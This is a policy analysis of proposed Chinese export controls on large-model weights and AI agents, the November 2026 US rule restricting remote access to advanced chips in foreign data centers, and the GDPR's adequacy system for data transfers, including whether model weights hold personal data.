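If officials measure the share in tokens, 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 15 billion tokens, or about 150,000 books. That could hold a great deal of sensitive material, which may be why the percentage alone is not sufficient. A developer can also teach a general model a specialty with a small amount of data at the end of training, and the first condition would exclude many such cases.

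The third condition is difficult to prove. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and a developer can test only some of the prompts that might cause this. More basically, companies may not know whether they hold important data, because only some industries have detailed rules for identifying it. Mondaq describes the car industry as the furthest ahead.

The two exceptions apply only to the important-data entry. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters and no sensitive training data would still be restricted because of its size.

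### Agents and cyber tools

An AI agent is a system that can plan a task, use other software and carry out a series of steps on its own. The draft would restrict agent technology that exceeds certain performance thresholds in planning, using tools, coordinating several agents or making decisions against opponents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that exports of such an agent would be prohibited, rather than restricted, if it were intended specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems.

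The cyber entries make a similar division. The draft would prohibit exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, automatically alters it to escape detection and could be used against sensitive systems. It would only restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, presumably because defenders need it too. As with the intrusion-software rules, officials would have to separate offensive tools from defensive ones.

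A strong general-purpose model could fall under a cyber entry, depending on how officials apply the thresholds and whether they treat it as a cyber technology. If the model fell under the prohibited entry, its developer could not use the easier procedures available for restricted models, including the one for open publication.

The remaining AI entries range from chip design and the management of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips to voice identification and translation of China's minority languages. The draft would also control some systems for detecting AI-generated images, video or sound. It would restrict exports of those with at least 98 percent accuracy and recall, and prohibit exports of those with at least 95 percent if their main use was protecting China's network data in cross-border transfers.

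### One model by four routes

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations and no sensitive data. The model is below the compute threshold but above the parameter threshold, so its core technology would be restricted regardless of its ranking. A closed model trained with that many operations would not normally have needed a license under the American rule of 2025.

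The company could offer this model abroad in four ways. The table's last column gives a cautious reading of the registration duty that applies until the revised catalogue takes effect.

| Route | Proposed treatment | Registration now |
|---|---|---|
| API access to servers in China | Outside the controls | Apparently not needed |
| Weights file for a foreign customer | Ordinary license | Needed |
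| The company's own servers abroad | Export, but an automatic license may be available | Probably needed if a foreign subsidiary receives the right to use the model |
| First open publication | Export, with an automatic license proposed | Unclear |

**API access.** MOFCOM says that the controls on large-model technology do not cover offering a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or an online software service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that a company that also sends controlled technical documents to a customer would have to assess those documents separately. MOFCOM gave this answer only for restricted models, so it does not settle whether foreigners could use an API to access a model trained on core data.

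A foreign customer who receives a model's weights file receives the technology, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property. Under the existing procedure for restricted technology, the company would apply for a letter of intent before beginning substantive negotiations. The local commerce and science authorities have 30 business days to decide. After the parties sign a contract, the company applies for the license, and MOFCOM has another 15 business days to decide. The two reviews can take nine working weeks, not counting the negotiations.

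A company that moved model weights to its own servers in Singapore would be exporting them, even if it kept control of them and gave customers there only API access. MOFCOM says an automatic license may be available where the risks are "relatively controllable", and gives a company's own overseas cloud as an example. An American company's cloud service might not qualify. This could affect developers such as Z.ai, which offers models through Amazon Web Services, but only if the model is restricted and was not already public.

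The proposed controls would not cover model technology that has already been published. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that a model's weights are not yet public before their first release, so a developer would need an automatic license before posting them. By contrast, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally let developers publish without permission.

This arrangement could favor open release. If the Hangzhou company wanted to supply its weights to several foreign customers, publishing them under an automatic license might be quicker than applying for an ordinary license for each customer. Anyone could then host the published file, but the company's unpublished code and training methods would remain restricted. MOFCOM could set conditions on the automatic license to stop companies from publishing weights just to avoid ordinary licensing.

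The rules for scientific papers are less clear. The controls do not cover a training method in a published paper, but a researcher may need permission to publish a restricted method for the first time. MOFCOM's list of cases for automatic licensing includes open-source release, overseas chip production, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. Papers are not on the list, although its wording allows for other cases.

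Companies could also put a "lightweight" version of a model on phones and other devices abroad without falling under the controls. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight". A small model derived from the 2.4-trillion-parameter model might qualify, but a company could not safely assume the same of a compressed copy of the whole model.

### The Manus case

Manus, a Chinese startup that developed AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM reviewed the deal. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then led a security review that resulted in the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk.

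Chinese officials see such moves partly as a response to American investment rules. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, says that some American funds have required Chinese companies in their portfolios to leave China. It gives the example of an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its staff and technology to the United States.

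Announcement 48 addresses these sales in another way, by now requiring companies to register an export when the owner or "actual controller" of listed technology in China becomes a foreign entity. ChinaTalk argues that this effectively codifies the Manus case, and that a similar deal would need an export license even if the company moved its legal home.

The argument is persuasive for a company whose technology is still in China. If a company has already moved its code and weights to Singapore, a later sale may not involve "technology in China", but the earlier move would have been an export, so officials could require a license at that stage. The technology would also have to be on the list. For a company like Manus, this would probably depend on the thresholds for agents rather than the three tests for large models.

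Requiring an export license would give the Chinese government a power over company sales that American export rules generally do not provide. Its limits are still vague. Greenberg Traurig notes that the announcement does not define "actual controller" or explain how the term applies to companies that foreigners control through contracts instead of shares. A minority investment that leaves control unchanged would not by itself require registration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that a sale to a foreign-owned company inside China might require it, even if the technology and its staff stayed where they were.

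### What has applied since October 16

The three tests, the data entries and the automatic licenses are proposals, but the registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. It applies to all 40 technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect, and also covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. An exporter must register in four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
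2. It allows someone abroad to use technology from China, for example by licensing a model's weights.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. MOFCOM specifically requires registration.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report its recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration gives the ministry information but is not a license, so an exporter can register a technology that the draft would later prohibit. The proposed prohibition does not yet apply.

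It is less clear whether publishing a model openly requires registration. The developer doesn't license the model to a particular foreign customer, but an open license does let people abroad use it. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. A developer planning to publish a model above one of the thresholds would have good reason to ask MOFCOM first.

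ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministries introduced registration along with a draft. The information from registration could help them decide which exports to license, since they would otherwise know little about private transfers of weights. It could also help them act before the revision is complete. Mondaq explains that under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can temporarily restrict or prohibit a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

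Companies also had a reason to release models quickly, because any model already public when the revised catalogue took effect would be outside the new controls. A developer with a nearly finished model above two trillion parameters could avoid the uncertainty by releasing it early, perhaps with less time for safety testing.

### A brake on open release or a routine revision

The public could comment on the technologies, thresholds and easier procedures until November 15, according to IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). There is no sign that the ministries had issued a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article, dated December 3, still describes a draft, but the firm seems to have written it during the consultation, so it is weak evidence of what happened afterward. Exporters must continue to register until a final version takes effect.

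Some foreign observers think the draft could slow the open release of Chinese models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could face uncertainty about future releases. Models already on their servers would be unaffected, but businesses that depend on regular improvements would have to consider that the next version might arrive late or only as an API. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and showed that better relations with the West would not stop China from acting.

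MOFCOM calls the draft a regular revision that targets no country. The ministry says that most AI technology could still leave China freely and that it consulted research institutes, industry groups and major companies before publishing the draft. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* argue that China needs to update its list because it now exports advanced technology as well as importing it. The ministry also wants to encourage open-source AI, and says that exports under an automatic license could basically proceed as soon as the company reports them (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

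The draft would cover few models today, but it is hard to call routine. It would be the first version of the catalogue to control the weights of large models, and the interim registration has no known precedent. The parameter test would also cover more models with each generation.

There is less evidence that the draft would slow open release. It offers publication an automatic license and leaves published models uncontrolled, which a government that wanted to stop publication would have little reason to do. But companies would have to report a release beforehand, giving officials a chance to object that the current catalogue does not provide. Greenberg Traurig notes that MOFCOM has yet to define the procedure or who qualifies. If MOFCOM must approve every complete application within a day or two, developers would barely notice the requirement. If officials can ask for more tests or refuse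 a model because it is too capable, they could delay or prevent the release of the models foreign users most want.

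## The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing

A company that can neither buy advanced chips nor obtain another developer's weights can still rent chips in a foreign data center, train its own model on them and download the result. In November 2026, BIS restricted this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which means it took effect, on November 19, before public comment. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, so the United States now controls the computing power used to train a model more tightly than the finished weights.

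### Renting chips instead of buying them

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any country for a company headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by having them delivered to Singapore. The rules were less clear about whether the company could rent someone else's chips. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centers in neighboring countries grew to meet Chinese demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of AI chips.

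For a developer, renting chips can work almost as well as owning them. A company in Shenzhen could upload its training data to Malaysia, direct the training from its own offices and download a one-terabyte model within minutes. No chip would enter China, and no American developer would have exported any weights. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to evade the existing chip restrictions.

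### When a supplier needs a license

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell Nvidia servers to a data center in Norway. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, it needs a US license if all of these conditions hold:

1. The servers are subject to the EAR and contain advanced AI chips on the US control list. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but section 744.24 has no such minimum.
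2. The server maker has "knowledge" of the data center's prohibited use at the time of the sale. Awareness of a high probability is enough.
3. The data center is outside the United States. It can be in any country, however friendly.
4. The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), counting any sites linked to it.
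5. That access goes "to or for" companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

No license exception is available, but BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore let a data center keep serving a Chinese customer. It can also tell a supplier by letter that a particular sale needs a license.

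National Law Review notes that section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. The provider would still have to consider the May 2025 guidance, which warned Americans about helping to train models for companies from D:5 countries.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

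TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip for training AI, it works out as about 989.5 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits, or roughly 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip puts a data center over the threshold. National Law Review gives these equivalents for newer hardware:

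| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A company that rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it could match the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's R1 base model in about four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold thus allows a company to train an efficient, capable model, but not to carry out the largest training runs.

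WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in an unlisted country receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP each year without a license, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the old figure limited a customer's yearly purchases, while the new one measures the computing power that restricted companies can use at a data center.

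A company could also stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals across unconnected data centers. Renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites would give it 7,000 chips. But chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to allow this might turn them into "linked data centers", which BIS defines as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection between the sites is enough. The loophole would be more useful for training several smaller models or running finished ones. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted companies separate from the rest.

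### Training or supplying a model for someone else

The word "for" extends the rule to some customers whose owners have no connection to a restricted country. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that access also counts when the data center's customer trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. If a Singaporean consultancy used 1,000 rented H100s to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, a supplier that knew this would need a license to send the data center more chips. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a foreign firm to do the training and send back the weights.

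"Providing" a model is harder to interpret. It presumably includes handing over weights, but it might also include giving customers API access. If it does, a French developer that ran its chatbot in a rented Irish data center and sold access to Chinese businesses could create a license requirement for the data center's suppliers. BIS would then have to decide whether to count all the computing power the developer rented or only the part that served Chinese customers.

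The rule has one exception, for a "commercial recommender system", which only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to recommend products if the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software, so the company would lose it if it also used the chips for a chatbot.

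### What suppliers and data centers must check

To show that it lacks knowledge, the Taiwanese server maker in the example must learn about its customer's customers. BIS expects it to obtain the results of the data center's customer checks and produce them on request. These checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. They are broader than the headquarters test for the license, so a data center may have to investigate a Malaysian customer's Chinese shareholders even if the customer turns out to be unrestricted.

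If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they need. A supplier that sells without a license must notify the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

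National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. If the Norwegian data center bought its servers for a university and later rented 1,000 of the H100s to a Shenzhen company, BIS would treat the change as an in-country transfer, and the data center would need a license. The license requirement applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and American companies' foreign data centers are not exempt.

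Enforcement will be difficult because most of the evidence is in foreign companies' customer records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. That could help detect smuggling, but someone in Shenzhen could still be using a chip in Norway remotely.

BIS can pressure operators by cutting off future supplies. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Even in this prominent case, the listing took a long time. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in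 late 2025.

### Ninety days for existing operations

Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is apparently not enough, so operators also depend on how quickly BIS decides.

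WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS also did not say which prohibition the license would lift for an operator. The transition gives existing customers some time, but the rule has applied to new sales since the day of publication, except for shipments already in transit.

Operators also have to consider BIS's interpretation of an older control, section 744.23. BIS says that since 2023 this section has already required a license to export chips to a foreign data center if a restricted company is the buyer or uses more than half of the computing power. The older control and the new one can therefore produce different results:

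| H100s in the data center | Rented to a Chinese company | More than half? | Over 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. The operator in the table's last row is in an awkward position because its license application could reveal what BIS regards as an existing violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect applying a new prohibition retroactively. The objection is persuasive because the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing power, and BIS's published advice suggested that renting it out was not an export.

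### Five more restricted destinations

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips sent to or within Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies however the buyer intends to use the chips. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transactions to BIS every month.

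The five countries have not joined Country Group D:5. A Brazilian company can still rent chips in Norway without counting toward the threshold, unless it has a restricted parent or is working for a restricted company. For chip shipments, though, the addition works like a restricted-country list. Suppose a data center has no restricted customers:

| Buyer of the chips | Data center in Poland | Data center in Malaysia |
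|---|---|---|
| American company | No license | No license, but monthly reports |
| German company | No license | License needed |
| Malaysian company | No license | License needed |

The AI Diffusion Rule left both Poland and Malaysia off its approved list. The November 2026 rule restricts Malaysia by name but not Poland. Its exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over German companies in Malaysia, although German companies are not obviously more likely to divert chips.

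According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. It says licensing decisions will consider each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement, which gives the five governments a reason to tighten their own rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

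### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, a more direct way to control rented computing power. The bill would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* reproduces an official summary that defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to reach an item under US jurisdiction.

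The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate had not passed it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but not the Senate.

BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority. WilmerHale doubts that the agency can impose every part of the November rule without that authority. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue it.

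The bill's existence weakens BIS's position but does not prove that BIS lacks the authority, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has. BIS has a good argument for new shipments, because it is controlling hardware, and export licenses have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. Its authority over chips already abroad is less certain, because the hardware stays in place and only the remote customer changes. BIS can reply that its definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, but a court might not accept that renting the same chips to a new customer is such a change.

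Congress could still settle this through the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that in late November lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the bill, including a permanent ban, taken from the AI OVERWATCH Act, on selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. Such a ban would also remove an inconsistency in current policy. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved direct sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. That is more than a thousand times the number of H100s that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a license.

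## The GDPR's approved-country system

Since 2000, the European Union has kept a list of countries approved to receive personal data. The list now falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR is meant to protect the people whom the data describe, so the European Commission approves countries based on their privacy laws and courts. More than 25 years of use provide plenty of evidence of how an approved-country list works for something that people can copy in seconds. The system may also govern some exports of model weights directly, because models can memorize personal data from their training sets.

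### A ladder of three rungs

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Articles 44 to 50 of the GDPR, reproduced in CNPD's *CHAPTER V*, a page from Luxembourg's data protection authority, set the conditions for sending it outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The conditions also cover *onward transfers*, in which the recipient passes the data to another foreign country. An exporter works down a ladder:

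1. If the Commission has adopted an *adequacy decision*, a finding that the destination protects personal data well enough, the exporter needs no further authorization.
2. If there is no such decision, the exporter can provide safeguards. The usual choice is *standard contractual clauses*, a ready-made contract published by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Corporate groups can instead ask an authority to approve internal rules that bind every member company.
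3. If neither is possible, the exporter can rely on a narrow exception. For example, the person concerned may have given explicit consent after hearing about the risks, or the transfer may be necessary for a lawsuit or to save a life.

Companies can use the standard clauses without any authority's approval, provided that the people whose data is transferred have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. A private contract therefore takes the place of the license used in export control, and a company in an unlisted country is in a better position than under the AI Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial. India's data protection law instead lets data go to any country that the government has not restricted.

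The GDPR does not define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, defined it in guidelines completed in February 2023. Under these guidelines, a transfer occurs when an exporter sends data to a separate organization in another country or gives that organization access to the data. Remote access from abroad can therefore count as a transfer. No transfer occurs when an employee opens the employer's files on a business trip to India, because the employee is part of the same organization.

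It is less clear whether publishing personal data online counts as a transfer. In 2003, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Lindqvist* that posting such data online was not a transfer to every country where people could read it. The case concerned a Swedish church volunteer's web page and was decided under the law that preceded the GDPR.

### How a country gets onto the list

The Commission examines a country's privacy laws, the powers of its police and intelligence services to obtain data, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. It also looks for an independent supervisory authority and considers the country's international commitments. It checks the rules on onward transfer because data could otherwise pass through an approved country to an unapproved one. Japan, for instance, agreed to additional rules that limit where its companies may send data they receive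 from the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote before the Commission adopts it. The EDPB's opinion is not binding, but the member states can block a decision. Approval usually takes a qualified majority, which means 55 percent of the states, together representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

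| Country | Formal procedure began | Decision adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | September 5, 2018 | January 23, 2019 | Under five months |
| South Korea | June 16, 2021 | December 17, 2021 | Six months |
| United States (present decision) | December 13, 2022 | July 10, 2023 | Seven months |
| Brazil | September 5, 2025 | January 26, 2026 | Under five months |

These periods exclude most of the work. The Commission had named Japan and South Korea as priorities in January 2017, so Korea waited almost five years for approval. It had to reform its law in 2020 to strengthen its data protection authority. Brazil already had a law much like the GDPR, and the EDPB stressed how closely the two systems matched (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

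By August 2026 the list had 16 countries and territories: Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. The Commission has also approved the European Patent Organisation. Some approvals are partial. As CNPD points out, the Canadian decision covers only recipients subject to Canada's federal law on commercial data, and the American one covers only companies that have certified under a special program.

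The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend, amend or repeal it. It has been slow to review them. It approved Switzerland in 2000 but did not publish its first review of that decision, or of ten other old ones, until January 2024. Its first report on South Korea appeared in July 2026, four years and seven months after the decision. The United Kingdom's approval was stricter, because it was set to expire after four years. The Commission extended it by six months in 2025 and then renewed it.

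### How the United States lost its listing twice

The Commission first approved transfers to the United States in 2000, through a program called Safe Harbor. American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles could receive European data. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed the scale of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country whose intelligence agencies could read it.

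In October 2015, the Court of Justice annulled the approval of the US Safe Harbor framework in *Schrems I*, because American national security requirements overrode the Safe Harbor principles and Europeans had no effective legal remedy. The Court also held that every approved country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not be identical.

The Commission approved a successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The American government had promised limits on surveillance and created an ombudsperson to handle complaints from Europeans. Four years later, in *Schrems II*, the Court annulled this approval as well. It found that American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence services.

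The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses but made them harder to use. A contract binds the company that signs it but not that company's government, so the exporter must check whether local law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it does not, and no additional measure solves the problem, the exporter must stop the transfer. Every exporter that uses the clauses must therefore make a smaller version of the Commission's own assessment.

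### What companies did from July 2020 to July 2023

More than 5,000 companies had certified under Privacy Shield. The ruling took effect at once, and the EDPB refused a grace period. Most companies that still needed to send data to the United States switched to the standard clauses, and some moved storage to European data centers. The Commission issued new clauses in June 2021 and gave companies until December 27, 2022 to replace their old contracts.

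The EDPB also advised exporters on additional technical measures. Encryption works if the foreign company only stores the data and the key stays in Europe. But the EDPB could think of no effective technical measure for a cloud provider that had to process readable data in a country whose authorities had excessive powers. A large share of ordinary cloud services fell into this category, and most companies continued to use them.

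Enforcement came slowly. In early 2022, the Austrian and French authorities found that websites using Google Analytics, a tool for measuring traffic, had transferred visitors' data unlawfully. In May 2023, the Irish authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transferring data under the standard clauses, which thousands of other companies also used. It gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers, but the United States regained its listing less than two months later, before the suspension took effect. A company that ignored the problem for three years was therefore quite likely to avoid a penalty.

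### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

President Biden prepared for the third listing with an executive order in October 2022. It limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and provided for a new Data Protection Review Court that could make binding decisions on complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved the resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) on July 10, 2023. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

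Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. He appealed on October 31, on four grounds set out in Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025):

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent enough.
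- The review court is not a tribunal established by law, because the executive branch created it.
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a court or independent authority.
- The president can secretly add to the purposes for which they may do so.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026. A different problem had arisen on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the DPF. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the European Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) pointed out that the approval describes FTC members as removable only for specific failings, and asked the European Commission to assess whether the ruling affected the framework.

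American and European officials say it does not. Duball reports that the Commission's representative at a November conference described an "ongoing assessment" but expected no consequences. She added that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Propp and Swire (2026) also argue that the ruling does not undo the system for surveillance complaints. One reason to agree is that executive rules protect the review court's judges from dismissal, whereas *Slaughter* struck down a limit imposed by Congress. But a president can repeal executive rules, so this protection may not last.

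*Slaughter* may not help Latombe much. The General Court judged the decision as of the date of its adoption, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*, a Swedish legal commentary. In *Schrems I*, which an Irish court had referred to it, the Court of Justice took later events into account. Schrems is preparing a third challenge, based partly on *Slaughter*, but had not filed it by mid-November. Companies can continue to rely on the decision until a court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it, as Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) explains.

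### Whether weights contain personal data

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data, so it restricts transfers of model weights only if the weights contain personal data. European authorities have disagreed about whether they do.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in its July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The paper uses the invented name Mia Müller as an example. A model splits the name into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each is to follow another in a given context. The model file contains no entry for Mia Müller. The paper contrasts this with a library card number, which refers to one particular person even though it is only a row of digits.

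The HmbBfDI acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal information from models, particularly fine-tuned ones. It considered this weak evidence because such attacks take expertise and money and may be illegal, and because an attacker usually needs the original training data to tell a memorized fact from an invented one. EU law counts only means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

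The EDPB took a different view in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* answers questions from the Irish authority about AI models, none of which concerned transfers abroad. It concludes that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the chance of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the chance of someone obtaining it through prompts, even by accident, are both insignificant.

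The EDPB has the better argument on storage. If a short prompt reliably produces a real person's address without containing it, the information must come from the weights, however the model splits the words. The HmbBfDI's point about effort is stronger, but it supports the case-by-case test that the EDPB adopted. Even the HmbBfDI may have changed its mind. In a submission to a German consultation, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) reports from two unnamed sources that the authority expressly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne.

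The federal German authority wrote in a July 2025 press release that language models can reproduce personal information word for word, and made this the starting point of its consultation (BfDI, 2025). The Swiss law firm VISCHER, which takes a position between the two camps, treats the prompt as what identifies a person, so the same model may contain personal data in one use but not in another, depending on which prompts are reasonably likely.

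The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question for weights. Two copyright judgments from November 2025 show how courts may disagree. The High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which they reproduced in response to simple prompts. Neither case concerned privacy, and the results may differ partly because the Munich court had clear examples of memorization.

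In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organization with the key but not for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A later opinion by Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, dealt with a German website that automatically sent its visitors' internet addresses to Google in the United States. According to Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026), he concluded on November 5, 2026, that an address can be personal data even for a sender who cannot identify the visitor, if the sender knew or should have known that the recipient could. If the Court agrees and applies the same reasoning to models, a developer could not defend an export by showing only that its own staff had failed to extract any names from the model.

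Lawmakers could also change the test. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to specify in the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

### A model fine-tuned on patient records

Suppose a hospital in Munich fine-tunes an open-weight model on 200,000 discharge letters and wants to send the weights to a software company in India, a country without an adequacy decision. The hospital first needs a lawful reason to train on health data, since the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The EDPB's opinion expressly does not address that requirement.

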